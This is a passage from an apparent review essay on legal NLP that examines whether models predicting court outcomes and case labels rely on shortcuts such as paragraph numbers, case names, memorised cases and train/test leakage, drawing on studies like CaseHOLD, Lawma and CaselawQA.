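A model can retain a cue even when the detector used during training fails to find it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used the same method to try to remove information about Twitter users' race, inferred from dialect, from a small neural network that classified the mood of tweets. The detector ended at 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They then froze the network and trained a new detector of the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. In their other experiments, the new detector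 reached between 57.3% and 63.1%. Researchers still test whether information has been removed by training a classifier afterwards, for example in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026). Santosh and colleagues don't report such a test, so it is unclear how much information about country, length or wording their models kept.

The prediction scores give some reason to doubt that the model lost the ability to spot inadmissible cases. With all three detectors, macro-F1 for any violation was 81.53, only about a point below the model with just the paragraph numbers removed. Many "no violation" labels depend on inadmissible cases, so the score should probably have fallen further if the model could no longer spot them. Perhaps it recognised them from their facts, since a late complaint may well read differently. Or it may have found other cues, which the study suggests is at least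 part of the explanation.

### Agreement with a legal expert

The method mainly aimed to make models focus on the passages a lawyer would consider important. To measure this, Santosh and colleagues used integrated gradients, which scores each token's contribution to the prediction. The technique gradually changes a blank input into the real text and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each token along the way. They then combined the token scores into a length-adjusted score for each paragraph.

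They then compared the highest-scoring paragraphs with those a legal expert had marked. If the expert marked six, they took the model's top six and counted how many matched. The figures below are the average percentages that matched.

| Task | Chance | Baseline | Numbers removed | All three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.22 | 29.73 | 31.53 | 34.48 |
| Which articles the state violated | 36.65 | 40.10 | 41.93 | 45.95 |
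| Same, but told which articles the applicant invoked | 36.65 | 41.36 | 41.86 | 44.91 |

The last two rows come from a later dataset that has only admissible cases, so they don't measure the effect of removing the admissibility cues described above. But the method moved the models' focus towards the expert's in these ordinary cases too.

The samples were small, with 25 test cases for the first row and 50 for the others. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the baseline's 3.45-point lead over chance on article violation could easily be luck. There is stronger evidence for the gain from the detectors, because the two models were compared on the same cases. On article violation, the p-value for the full method against the model with only the numbers removed was 0.008. It was 0.071 in the last row, and 0.164 on another 25 validation cases for any violation.

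The full method's agreement with the expert is still closer to chance than to perfect, and more than half of its top paragraphs were ones the expert hadn't marked. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that considerable differences from human experts remain. Although agreement improved, predictions of which articles the state had violated did not, with macro-F1 going from 58.80 to 58.06.

The expert marks are an imperfect standard too. For the article tasks, they come from an earlier project that asked a lawyer which paragraphs supported the applicant's allegations, not quite the same as asking which ones justified the court's finding. Legal experts also disagree about which passages matter, so 100% agreement isn't a realistic target.

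### Whether highlighted words show what a model uses

When the highlighted passages match an expert's choices poorly, the model may be relying on the wrong passages, or the highlighting method may be misidentifying the passages it relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested highlighting methods on models where they knew which words mattered. They planted made-up words in film reviews and online comments so that the words determined the label, then fine-tuned BERT on a mix of planted and ordinary examples. These models scored almost 100% on new planted examples, while models trained without the planted words scored 50%, so the first group must have relied on those words.

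Integrated gradients often failed to find the planted words. When a text had one planted word, the method ranked it first in 16% to 99% of texts, depending on the dataset and on settings such as what counts as a blank input. A much simpler method, which measures only how sensitive the prediction is to each token, found the word 99% of the time. The planted words were artificial and the texts were shorter than most court opinions, so these rates don't carry over directly. But they mean that a modest match between integrated gradients and an expert can't by itself show that a model reasons badly.

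Later work on this court has found even less agreement. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) compared highlights from a fine-tuned LegalBERT with the paragraphs that the judges cited in their reasoning. The correlations were close to zero, none above 0.094. The researchers also tried to erase legal concepts, such as the presumption of innocence, from the model's representation of each case, and its predictions hardly changed. They conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. The erasure result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears, because a classifier couldn't find many of the concepts in the representation to begin with, so trying to erase them would not change the predictions.

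Namazov and colleagues rebuilt the dataset using cases up to December 2025. They discarded the inadmissible ones, which left 1,573 cases in which the court found no violation, and paired these with an equal number of violations. A fine-tuned LegalBERT scored an F1 of 0.77, well above the 0.50 or so expected from guessing. Such models can therefore learn more than how to recognise inadmissible cases, but the score doesn't show whether they learn law or other cues, such as the country.

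They then asked a legal expert to judge the fragments that two highlighting methods had picked out as the grounds for predictions in ten cases with violations. The fragments neither supported the finding nor sufficed for it in nine of the cases with one method and seven with the other. The expert saw the fragments without their context, and many were too broken to read, so these results partly reflect a failure of the highlighting. In the one case that the study prints in full, more than half of the 25 fragments straddle what look like paragraph numbers, running from 4 to 19. This could be the earlier paragraph-number cue, or the method may favour paragraph breaks. Deleting the numbers at test time, as in the 2022 study, would help distinguish these explanations, but Namazov and colleagues don't report doing so.

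Highlights are more useful for suggesting what to test than for proving what a model uses. For example, "represented" stood out among the predictive words, and inserting it then changed a prediction. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) reports a similar check on a model that predicts outcomes in criminal cases. Integrated gradients gave the most weight to the clerks' notes, and removing one kind of input at a time also showed that the notes were the most important. This is reasonable evidence that the notes matter, but it doesn't show which words in them do.

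Large models that only receive written instructions can explain their predictions in prose, which is far easier to read than highlights. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases from this court. The model cited 81% to 86% of the fact paragraphs the court had relied on, but it also cited many others. Law students rated its reasoning fairly highly, but their ratings barely correlated with whether its predictions were right (0.08). Its accuracy was 77% to 82%, depending on the instructions, while answering "violation" every time would have scored 77%. The sample is small and the model is no longer the newest. Still, citing the right paragraphs in an explanation doesn't establish that they produced the prediction, and most of the model's internal reasoning was hidden from the researchers.

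## Case names and citations in the CaseHOLD test of legal holdings

The name of an earlier case can be a legal reason for a result, unlike the names of the parties and judges in the human rights cases. A holding is the legal rule that a court established or applied in deciding a case. US courts have to follow the holdings of certain earlier decisions, so a judge backs up a statement of law by citing a case that established it. A model that ignores the name of a cited case therefore isn't necessarily doing what a lawyer would want.

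The main evidence comes from CaseHOLD, a set of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions about US court opinions, which Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) introduced in *When Does Pretraining Help?*. American judges often follow a citation with a short note in parentheses that begins "holding that". To make each question, they removed one of these notes from a passage of an opinion. The model reads the passage, which averages 136 words, and picks the missing note from five options.

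### One question from the test

In the example that Zheng and colleagues print, some restaurants had used the name "Del Monico's" without permission. The judge writes that this was likely to confuse consumers, and cites *CommScope, Inc. of N.C. v. CommScope (U.S.A.) International Group Co.* The options, shortened here, are that:

- the plaintiff had a claim because the defendant deliberately registered a company name confusingly similar to the plaintiff's CommScope trademark (the correct answer)
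- the plaintiff had a claim for breach of contract because the government failed to buy insurance as agreed
- the plaintiff had a claim for tortious interference
- the plaintiff had no claim for inducing a breach of contract, because she hadn't shown that there was an enforceable contract
- the plaintiff had a claim in his individual capacity.

There are at least three ways to answer this question correctly. A reader can follow the argument, which is about confusing names, and choose the only option on that subject. A reader who knows the CommScope case can recall what it decided. A program that understands none of the text can select the only option containing the word "CommScope", which also appears in the citation.

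The wrong options are real holdings from other citations. Zheng and colleagues chose the ones most similar to the correct answer by TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. They excluded any with a similarity above 0.75 because those would be too hard to tell apart from the correct answer. The options therefore resemble each other, but the wrong ones were not matched to the passage. The judge wrote the correct answer for this passage, so it will often share more words with the passage than the wrong answers do.

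The method may also leave a cue in the answer options. All four wrong options were chosen because they resemble the correct one, so the correct one will tend to be the most typical of the five. Niven and Kao found a problem of this kind by training a model on the answer options alone. The same baseline would be easy to run on CaseHOLD, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one.

### Fine-tuned models and the warning about key words

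The 2021 paper was mainly about whether pretraining on legal text helps. A BERT model fine-tuned on CaseHOLD reached a macro-F1 of 0.613, where guessing gives about 0.20. The best model, which Zheng and colleagues pretrained from scratch on US decisions, reached 0.695. A law student scored 94% on a pilot version. The two model scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the best models of October 2026 get about 88% without fine-tuning on the task.

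Zheng and colleagues excluded the opinions used to build CaseHOLD from the pretraining data, but many other opinions cite the same cases and describe their holdings in similar words. The researchers therefore warned that the gains from legal pretraining might come mainly from "attending to only a key word", such as a case name, and suggested that later work distinguish remembering case names from understanding the passage.

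The CaseHOLD paper also compared a legal BERT model with a general one trained for just as long, using passages cut down to their first few words. The legal model's lead averaged about 6 points for passages longer than 20 words and about 4 points for passages of 5 words. The blank usually comes near the end of a passage, so most of the shorter versions would have lost the cited case. The legal model still led, which is some evidence that its lead didn't depend on recognising that case. Other case names earlier in the passage could still have helped.

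Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, fine-tuned a general BERT model and three legal ones on CaseHOLD, with F1 scores from 0.620 to 0.687. To find which words were important, he applied integrated gradients, the highlighting method that Santosh and colleagues used on human rights cases. Most tokens scored close to zero, but the token "v", as in "Smith v. Jones", often had a clearly negative score.

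The result is too ambiguous to show that the models were using case names. In Belew's results, the scores were mostly negative when a model was right and positive when it was wrong, so a negative score doesn't mean that a token pushed the model away from the right answer. Nearly every case name contains a "v", so its score can't show that any particular case mattered. These models also score each of the five options separately alongside the same passage, so a "v" in the passage is present every time and affects the choice only through the way it combines with each option.

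Belew's six printed examples are more informative than his averages. In all six, the passage ends before the blank, apparently because it was too long for the model, and four stop mid-sentence. The citation just before the blank is probably missing too, yet at least one model got most of these questions right. In one, the passage breaks off after the words "direct evidence of", and the correct option begins by defining direct evidence. In another, a police officer searches a purse, and the correct option is about a purse search.

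If these examples are typical, the fine-tuned models answered most questions without seeing the name of the cited case. Case names would then be less of a concern for these models than Zheng and colleagues feared, and shared vocabulary more of one. Belew's scores are within about a point of the 2021 scores, so the original models may have had the same limit on input length.

Belew attributes most of the differences between the models to how they split text into tokens. General BERT breaks "habeas" into three pieces, while one legal model had no tokens for commas or brackets, so it received the punctuation in every citation as an unknown symbol. On about a third of the test questions (1,722 of 5,314), some of the four models were right and others were wrong. Some of those right answers are lucky guesses, but the disagreement suggests that success often depended on details that have little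 to do with law. Zheng and colleagues also found a few questions where their legal model seemed to respond to legal language, such as the difference between "may" and "must", but phrases like these didn't predict its successes in a statistical test.

### Replacing the citations with invented ones

Memorization is a greater concern with large general-purpose models, because their training data probably includes the opinions themselves. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested eight such models on the 5,314 test questions, using only written instructions and no fine-tuning. The best, GPT-4o, reached a macro-F1 of 0.744.

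Arvin tested whether GPT-4o was reciting what it had memorised by having a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each passage with invented case names and citations. For example, "Ellenburg, 519 F.3d at 198" became "Johnson, 620 P.2d at 345". The rewriting typically changed about 10% of the passage. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell only to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin cautiously concludes that GPT-4o's performance doesn't come from memorising case law.

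The result is good evidence that GPT-4o can usually find the right holding without the real names. The conclusion about memory is weaker, because about 90% of each passage was still in the judge's exact words. A model that had memorised the opinion might still reproduce the missing note from the remaining text. Rewording the whole passage while keeping the names would test for that.

The 12% of answers that changed are hard to interpret. The score fell by only 1.6 points, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Some answers may have changed because GPT-4o had been using the names. But Arvin rewrote only the passage, not the options, so in a question like the CommScope one the invented name would no longer match the name in the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini may also have altered more than it was supposed to. And Arvin points out that language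 models sometimes change their answers after trivial edits, such as an extra space. He didn't test a version that reworded the passage but kept the names, so we can't tell how much of the 12% is ordinary instability. The missing test doesn't undermine his main point, though, since the names can't account for more than the 12%.

Knowing which questions changed would also help. When all eight of Arvin's models agreed, they were right 92% of the time, but on questions where they gave three different answers, their average accuracy was 40%. The passage in one of these harder questions is a series of footnotes about whether someone had ordered a telephone service, and it gives little idea of what the cited case decided. A real case name could greatly affect accuracy on questions like that and still barely change the overall score.

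### Removing the citation, or everything else

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, repeated Arvin's test on ten models, all newer than Arvin's except GPT-4o-mini. Demir also added two versions of each question. One removes the citation of the case in question, and the other shows only that citation, without the passage, as a cue-only baseline. Six of the models were ordinary chat models that generate text, and four were "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option. Demir didn't fine-tune any of them on the task. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models on the same 406 questions.

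| Model | Original | Citation removed | Invented names | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider v1.2 (decision model) | 90.1% | 87.7% | 89.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 83.5% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small | 73.4% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 34.7% |

Demir's rewriting was more careful. He started with 500 questions and threw out almost a fifth of them, 76 because the rewriting model had changed too much of the passage and 18 because he couldn't find the citation. Arvin doesn't report a check like this, so some of his 12% could well come from bad rewrites.

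The last column shows that strong models know a lot of case law. Some of their correct answers will come from hints in the citation, such as a company name that reappears in an option, but GPT-4o-mini had the same hints and got only 34.7%, so most of Gemini's lead over it probably comes from knowing the cases. The models still only had to recognize the right answer among the options. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) instead tested 21 prompted models on naming the authorities that an opinion had cited, without a search tool, and the best scored 6.8 out of 100.

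Yet removing the citation lowered the ten models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.2 points. This contradicts a common description of the benchmark. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses CaseHOLD to evaluate a legal model, describes it as a task that "cannot be solved by surface pattern matching" because the model has to connect the citation to its holding. Demir's models mostly didn't need the citation, but his test doesn't show whether they matched surface patterns or followed the argument.

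Demir concludes that models know much of the case law but don't depend on it. The second claim is slightly too strong, because all ten models did a little worse without the citation, which suggests that they made some use of it. The passage and the citation each point to the right answer, so a model could use both and still do well with only one of them.

### Replacing the case name with "Doe v. Roe"

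Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran almost the same experiment as Arvin but interpreted the result much more negatively. To test whether a model's answer depends on the authority it names in its explanation, they instructed open-weight models to reason step by step and name the authority they relied on. For CaseHOLD, they used 30 questions and six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else.

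When the case name was swapped, the answer changed in 0.0% to 21.7% of questions, depending on the model. These percentages come from small samples, from none out of 18 to five out of 23, because the software found a case name in only 24 of the 30 questions and some models didn't always give a usable answer. None out of 18 doesn't rule out an effect, since a model that changed its answer 15% of the time would still produce that result about once in 20 tries. The swap also seems to have left the volume and page numbers in place, and a model that has memorised these can identify the case from them as precisely as from its name.

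For the other three tasks, Sadhu and colleagues changed the legal question. In the human rights cases, for example, they asked about the article on torture instead of the article on private life. The last column below covers only cases where the two questions have different correct answers, so a perfect model would change its answer every time.

| Task | What changed | Answers that changed | Same, where they should have |
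|---|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD | Name of the cited case | 0.0–21.7% | – |
| European human rights cases | Convention article | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| Subject of US Supreme Court opinions | Subject area | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contract clause | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |

The last column shows a real problem with these models, which often gave the same answer to two questions that needed different ones. The CaseHOLD row can't be compared with the others because its question stayed the same, so its low numbers are not evidence that models rely less on precedents than on treaty articles.

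Sadhu and colleagues ran the control that Arvin lacked, but only on the human rights cases. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of the answers on those cases. The CaseHOLD answers changed no more often than that, so the changes may reflect only instability, and the case name may have no effect on these small models.

### When a new citation should change the answer

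Arvin and Sadhu et al. both found that answers mostly stay the same when the name of the cited case changes. Arvin takes this as reassurance that the model isn't reciting from memory. Sadhu et al. take it as a sign that a model can name an authority without relying on it for the answer, though they acknowledge that the name may be redundant when the passage already reveals the answer.

I think the redundancy explanation is the best one here.

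The judge has usually just stated the point that the cited case supports, and the missing note restates it. Neither "Doe v. Roe" nor an invented citation makes another option correct, because neither identifies an actual holding. A careful lawyer and a program that only matched words would therefore both keep the same answer. Neither experiment includes a condition in which the right answer changes, so neither can show whether a model relies on the cited authority when it should.

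Changing a case name or citation should sometimes change a model's response. If the passage fits two of the options equally well, only knowledge of the cited case can decide between them, so a model should become less confident when the real name is removed. If the citation is replaced with a different real case, the right response depends on what that case held. That case may not support the judge's statement at all, which a lawyer checking the citation would need to know. Changing the parties' names shouldn't matter if the precedent is still identifiable.

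CaseHOLD is well suited to an experiment along these lines, because every wrong option is a real court's description of some other real case. Researchers could swap in the citation that belongs to one of the wrong options, and could separately strip the argument out of the passage. Three kinds of model would then behave differently:

| Passage | Citation | Relies on the argument | Relies on memory of the case | Checks one against the other |
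|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Original | Right | Right | Right |
| Intact | Invented | Right | Guesses | Right, but flags the citation |
| Argument removed | Original | Guesses | Right | Right |
| Intact | Case behind a wrong option | Keeps its answer | Switches to that option | Reports a mismatch |

Demir's versions roughly cover the first three rows, and his strongest models did well on all of them, so they can evidently use either source. The fourth row would show which source they rely on when the two conflict. That test would need a "none of these" option and a control that rewords the passage but keeps the citation. Masking any names in the options would stop a model from matching them. Using opinions published after the model's training would help rule out memory of the passage, though the cited cases would have to be older.

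The experiment should include fine-tuned models too. Demir fine-tuned a legal BERT model on CaseHOLD, where it reached 75.7%, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a modified version, but didn't run the name and citation tests on either. Neither Arvin nor Sadhu and colleagues fine-tuned any models on the task. It is therefore still largely unknown how much training on CaseHOLD leads a model to rely on case names.

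In one test, Demir changed the right answer to "none of these" in 1,670 questions by adding that option and replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case. The six text-generating models still picked a holding in 37.8% to 85.6% of these questions, and the four decision models in 30.1% to 60.8%. The model that did this least often also answered "none" in 26.2% of the questions where the correct holding was an option. The Qwen model fine-tuned on correct answers to this version of the test still picked a wrong holding 38.1% of the time.

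Some of these mistakes are forgivable, because a substitute holding can fit the passage well and only someone who knew the cited case could rule it out. But a lawyer needs to check whether the cited case supports the holding. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real case for something it doesn't support.

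## Recognising the case: subject labels for US appellate and Supreme Court opinions

In CaseHOLD, a citation can identify the earlier case that a judge relies on. A model that labels a whole opinion may instead recognise the opinion itself and recall or infer the label without using the argument. This matters in practice because scholars of US courts have begun to use language models to label opinions by subject, outcome and many other features.

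### The databases behind the labels

Most of this work takes its labels from two databases built by political scientists. Harold Spaeth's Supreme Court Database covers the US Supreme Court's decisions from 1946 onward. Donald Songer's database covers the Courts of Appeals, the federal courts one level below, and holds about 23,000 opinions from 1925 to 2002. In *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026) put this at about 5% of all the opinions those courts have published since 1891. For both databases, trained coders read each opinion and filled in a long list of fields, following a codebook that defines each field and its permitted answers.

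The best-known task is to predict the subject of a Supreme Court opinion, from either 15 broad topics or 279 narrow ones. *A Comparative Study of Classifying Legal Documents with Neural Networks* (Undavia, Meyers and Ortega, 2018) tested small neural networks, simpler than BERT, on 8,419 opinions. The best network reached 72.4% accuracy on the broad topics and 31.9% on the narrow ones. Word counts alone were enough for another classifier to reach 64.0% and 30.5%.

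Vocabulary is often a fair basis for a subject label. An opinion full of words like "taxpayer" and "deduction" is probably about tax, and the best network's F1 for federal taxation was 0.91. For due process it was only 0.37, although the test set had slightly more due process opinions (33) than tax opinions (25). Due process questions come up in disputes about almost anything, so a reader has to work out which legal question the Court decided. The legal model report *Thomson* gives the example of an opinion on whether back pay from a job discrimination settlement is taxable. The opinion belongs under taxation, but its vocabulary could mislead because much of its language presumably concerns discrimination.

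### Fine-tuning on 260 labels

In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2024) turned the fields of both databases into 260 multiple-choice tasks, called CaselawQA, that cover 24,916 opinions. They fine-tuned six open-weight models on all the tasks at once and called the resulting models Lawma. They also tested large general-purpose models, giving them the opinion, a description based on the codebook and an instruction to reason step by step.

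| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | – | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the best commercial model tested) | Written instructions only | 78% |
| Lawma, 135 million parameters | Fine-tuning | 82–83% |
| Lawma, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 86% |
| Lawma, 70 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 88% |

The commercial models date from early 2025 or earlier. Current ones are far stronger, so the table doesn't show that a small fine-tuned model would still outperform them.

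The amount of training data is more informative. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one task at a time. With 1,000 or fewer labelled examples, it matched or beat Claude on 7 of 10 selected tasks. A model is unlikely to learn an area of law from so few labels, and more likely learns how the coders used their categories and perhaps some associated proxy cues.

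A transfer test supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning the Llama model only on the appeals tasks raised its accuracy on the Supreme Court tasks from 50% to 64%, compared with about 89% for Lawma 8B, which also trained on the Supreme Court tasks, and about 80% for Claude. About a third of Lawma's total gain therefore carried over from the appeals tasks, and some of that may have come from practice with the multiple-choice format. The rest depended on training with the Supreme Court labels. This doesn't prove that Lawma uses proxy cues, because the two codebooks have different categories and conventions, which even a model with legal skill would have to learn.

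### Which answers are printed in the opinion

Some of the 260 tasks require legal analysis, but others require only finding something that an opinion usually states outright. For some appeals tasks, Songer's database reports how often two human coders agreed, which gives a rough ceiling for a model's performance. The last column shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Lawma, adjusted to the original mix of answers.

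| What the label records | Where a reader would look | Coders agreed | Lawma 8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which appeals court decided the case | Caption | 100% | 93.2% |
| Whether it affirmed or reversed | Result | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| Type of court that first decided the case | Procedural history | 83.2% | 80.1% |
| General subject | Facts and reasoning | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Whether the court's reading of procedural rules or precedent favoured the appellant | Reasoning | 78% | 75.2% |
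| Whether the decision was liberal or conservative | Subject and winner, then the codebook's rules | 94% | 80.5% |

Lawma comes closest to the coders on the procedural question, which requires legal analysis. But the coders agreed with each other on it only 78% of the time, so Lawma's 75.2% is weak evidence that it can do the analysis. The gap is largest for political direction, where the model has to combine several facts under rules the coders knew well.

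In the first row, the coders never disagreed about which court decided the case, yet Lawma got it wrong about 7% of the time. The 2025 conference version of *Lawma* treats the head matter, the material printed before an opinion, as part of the text, so the text should often have included the court's name. Where the name was missing, the model may have inferred the court from the judges' names or the precedents cited.

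Names are also the right evidence for some labels. One task is to identify a litigant's gender, and the permitted answers include "male - assumed because of name". Masking names would make that task harder for a careful human too. A name test on CaselawQA would therefore need separate results for each label, because an average over all 260 tasks would be hard to interpret.

### When related text is on both sides of the split

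A model can label a passage by recognising the case if other passages from the same opinion were in its training set. Suppose a dataset has 100 opinions, half about tax and half about labour law. Researchers cut each opinion into 10 passages, each of which mentions a party and carries the opinion's label. One model learns only which party names went with which label. Another ignores names and identifies the subject correctly 80% of the time. The researchers test both models on 200 of the 1,000 passages.

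| Correct out of 200 | Split by passage | Split by case |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers party names | 200 | 100 |
| Reads the subject | 160 | 160 |

If the researchers split the passages at random, almost every test passage comes from an opinion that also has passages in the training set, so the first model recognises the party and gives the right label. If they instead assign each whole opinion to either the training set or the test set, the test parties are all new to that model, and it has to guess. Splitting by passage would therefore rank a model that learned nothing about law above one that usually gets the subject right.

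Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, avoided this problem by always keeping passages from the same case together when splitting the data. They had 718 passages from 42 tax opinions and trained classifiers to identify each passage's function, such as stating a rule or giving procedural history. A simple classifier using LegalBERT's representations reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, and one using word counts reached 0.69. They didn't also test a split by passage, so the study doesn't show how much that would have inflated the scores.

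Their second experiment shows that a model can do well within a case without doing well across cases. They fine-tuned a small model to find a sentence missing from a legal argument, and tested it on cases it hadn't trained on. When all the candidate sentences came from the same case, the model's top 20 included a correct one 68% of the time. When they came from several cases, this fell to 16%, while keyword search reached 42%. The larger pool made the search harder, but the keyword result shows that the task was still feasible. Keyword search may have done better because names and unusual terms in the argument pointed to the right case.

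Even when each opinion is kept whole, related opinions can be divided between the training and test sets. The Supreme Court issued two opinions in *Brown v. Board of Education*, in 1954 and 1955, both about racial segregation in schools. Undavia and her co-authors assigned whole opinions to the sets at random, so a pair like this could be separated. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal benchmarks, makes this much less likely by using Supreme Court opinions from 1946 to 1982 for training and those from 1991 to 2016 for testing.

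CaselawQA puts each opinion on only one side of the train/test split, but the same dispute can appear in both its Supreme Court and appeals court databases. In one Supreme Court task, the model classifies the decision under review as liberal or conservative. In an appeals task, it answers almost the same question about the appeals court's own opinion. If the appeals opinion is in the training set and the Supreme Court opinion is in the test set, the model may already have trained on the answer. Lawma 8B beat Claude by 30 points on that Supreme Court task. Overlap probably explains little of this lead, since Songer's appeals court database is mostly a small sample, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't report checking for it.

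### When the model already knows the case

A clean split can't remove what a model learned in pretraining. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of US negligence opinions, acknowledges that the models it tests may have seen those opinions in training. Pretraining on an opinion doesn't in itself give a model the label, but textbooks, news reports and encyclopedia articles discuss famous opinions and state their subject and outcome. Both databases are public, so the labels may also be in the pretraining data. Splitting by date doesn't help if the model is newer than all the test opinions.

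A study from December 2025 set out to examine memorisation on the Supreme Court topic tasks. Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025), in *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, compared fine-tuned BERT models with Llama 3 and DeepSeek. These are the best accuracies for three of the models:

| Model | 15 topics | 279 topics |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.5% | 58.1% |
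| LegalBERT | 79.3% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek | 82.4% | 62.0% |

Ortega and his co-authors conclude that "prompt-based models with memories", such as DeepSeek, can be more robust than BERT. They mostly use "memory" to mean how much text a model can take in, or how much memory the computer has. DeepSeek received up to 5,000 tokens of each opinion, while the BERT models processed at most 512 at a time. DeepSeek's three-point lead on the broad topics could simply come from processing more of the opinion.

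The design can't distinguish a model that remembers an opinion from one that understands it. The paper doesn't state how it divided the opinions into training and test sets. It also reports no experiments that test whether a model can identify a case, or that use opinions too recent for the model to have seen.

DeepSeek may not have worked from instructions alone, because the method included a classification layer and a weighted training loss, which are parts of fine-tuning. The printed prompt for the broad topics also has a numbering error. It lists categories 0 to 12, but one worked example has the answer 13, and a drug-testing case has the answer 5, which the list defines as "Attorneys". The numbers in the examples seem to be one higher than in the list. A model that followed the list would get nearly every answer wrong, so the 82.4% probably reflects training on the labels or a different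 prompt.

None of the three studies that predict subject labels (Undavia's, Lawma and Ortega's) reports a test with the parties' names masked. Such a test would be useful, but a model could still recognise famous cases from their facts. Ortega's prompts include excerpts from opinions about an Orthodox Jewish officer whom the Air Force forbade to wear a yarmulke and a president who seized the steel mills in 1952. Neither excerpt names the parties, but anyone who has studied US constitutional law would recognise both cases. Replacing citations with invented ones, as Arvin did for CaseHOLD, would leave these facts in place.

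A better experiment would first mask the names and ask the model to identify the case. Researchers could then compare its accuracy on cases it identifies with its accuracy on similar cases it doesn't, and on opinions issued after its training. Identifying a case wouldn't prove that the model relied on memory, as Demir's results on CaseHOLD showed.

### Extracting the facts and then applying the codebook

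Another approach splits the labelling into steps that a person can check. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec did this for about 440,000 appeals court opinions from 1892 to 2025, using the open-weight model Qwen3-235B with written instructions and no fine-tuning. The run cost about $3,000 and took about a week.

The label that mattered most to them was political direction, which the codebook defines by the subject of the case and who won. The process has three steps:

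1. The model reads the opinion and records the parties, the outcome and the broad subject.
2. It reads the opinion again, with those facts in front of it. It chooses a narrower subject and the interest that matters under the codebook, such as a taxpayer or a criminal defendant, and records whether that party brought the appeal.
3. An ordinary computer program works out whether that party won and applies the codebook's rule.

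If a taxpayer appeals and the court reverses the decision below, the taxpayer has won, which the codebook counts as conservative. In the study's example of such a case, the model answers "liberal" when asked for the direction in a single step, while the program gives "conservative" from the extracted facts.

On the roughly 23,000 opinions that human coders had labelled, the process matched their labels for 90.2% of broad subjects, 87.0% of outcomes and 81.9% of political directions. The last figure is close to Lawma 8B's 80.5%, which suggests that explicit rules can largely replace thousands of labelled examples, although the test sets differ. When the coders had recorded two subjects, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec accepted a match with either. For narrow subjects, with more than 200 options, agreement was only 54.1%.

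The separate steps also show when a correct label rests on a mistake. The subject, the relevant interest, the winner and the party that appealed were all correct in 67.8% of cases. In another 14.1%, at least one was wrong but the direction was still right, so about one in six correct labels rested on a mistake. This can happen because two subjects may follow the same rule, or because two errors cancel out. In labour cases, the direction was right 67.4% of the time, but all four facts were right only 38.3% of the time. If a classifier gave only the final label, its score would be the same but these mistakes would not be visible.

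Some of these apparent mistakes may be the coders' own. The model's outcome labels matched the federal courts' administrative records 88.9% of the time, and the human coders' labels matched 88.3%. The model did much worse than the coders at labelling the subject of appeals from government agencies, matching the records 57.2% of the time compared with their 83.2%. It tended to label the underlying claim, such as civil rights, where the records classed the case as regulation.

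This approach doesn't rule out the model recognising the case or using proxy cues. The model receives the case name before its second reading, and the study doesn't report a run without the name. The model could also take "United States v." in the caption as a sign that a case is criminal. But the program that applies the codebook uses only the extracted facts, so a cue can affect the label only by changing one of them. A reader can check an extracted fact, such as whether the taxpayer won, against the court's order, which is much easier than finding out why a fine-tuned classifier answered "conservative".

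## Models trained to label the kind of argument a court makes

Some researchers train models to label the kind of argument a court makes, such as whether a judge argued from a statute's wording or its purpose. Learning to label arguments correctly seems closer to learning legal reasoning than learning to predict the winner does, because the task is to identify the argument. But judges often signal an argument with a stock phrase such as "plain meaning", and a model could learn these phrases without following the argument.

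### Formal and grand reasoning in the US Supreme Court

*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) labelled paragraphs by two styles of reasoning described by the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. In formal reasoning, a court applies a rule more or less mechanically and keeps political, social and economic considerations out of the decision. In grand reasoning, the court looks for the result that makes sense in light of those considerations.

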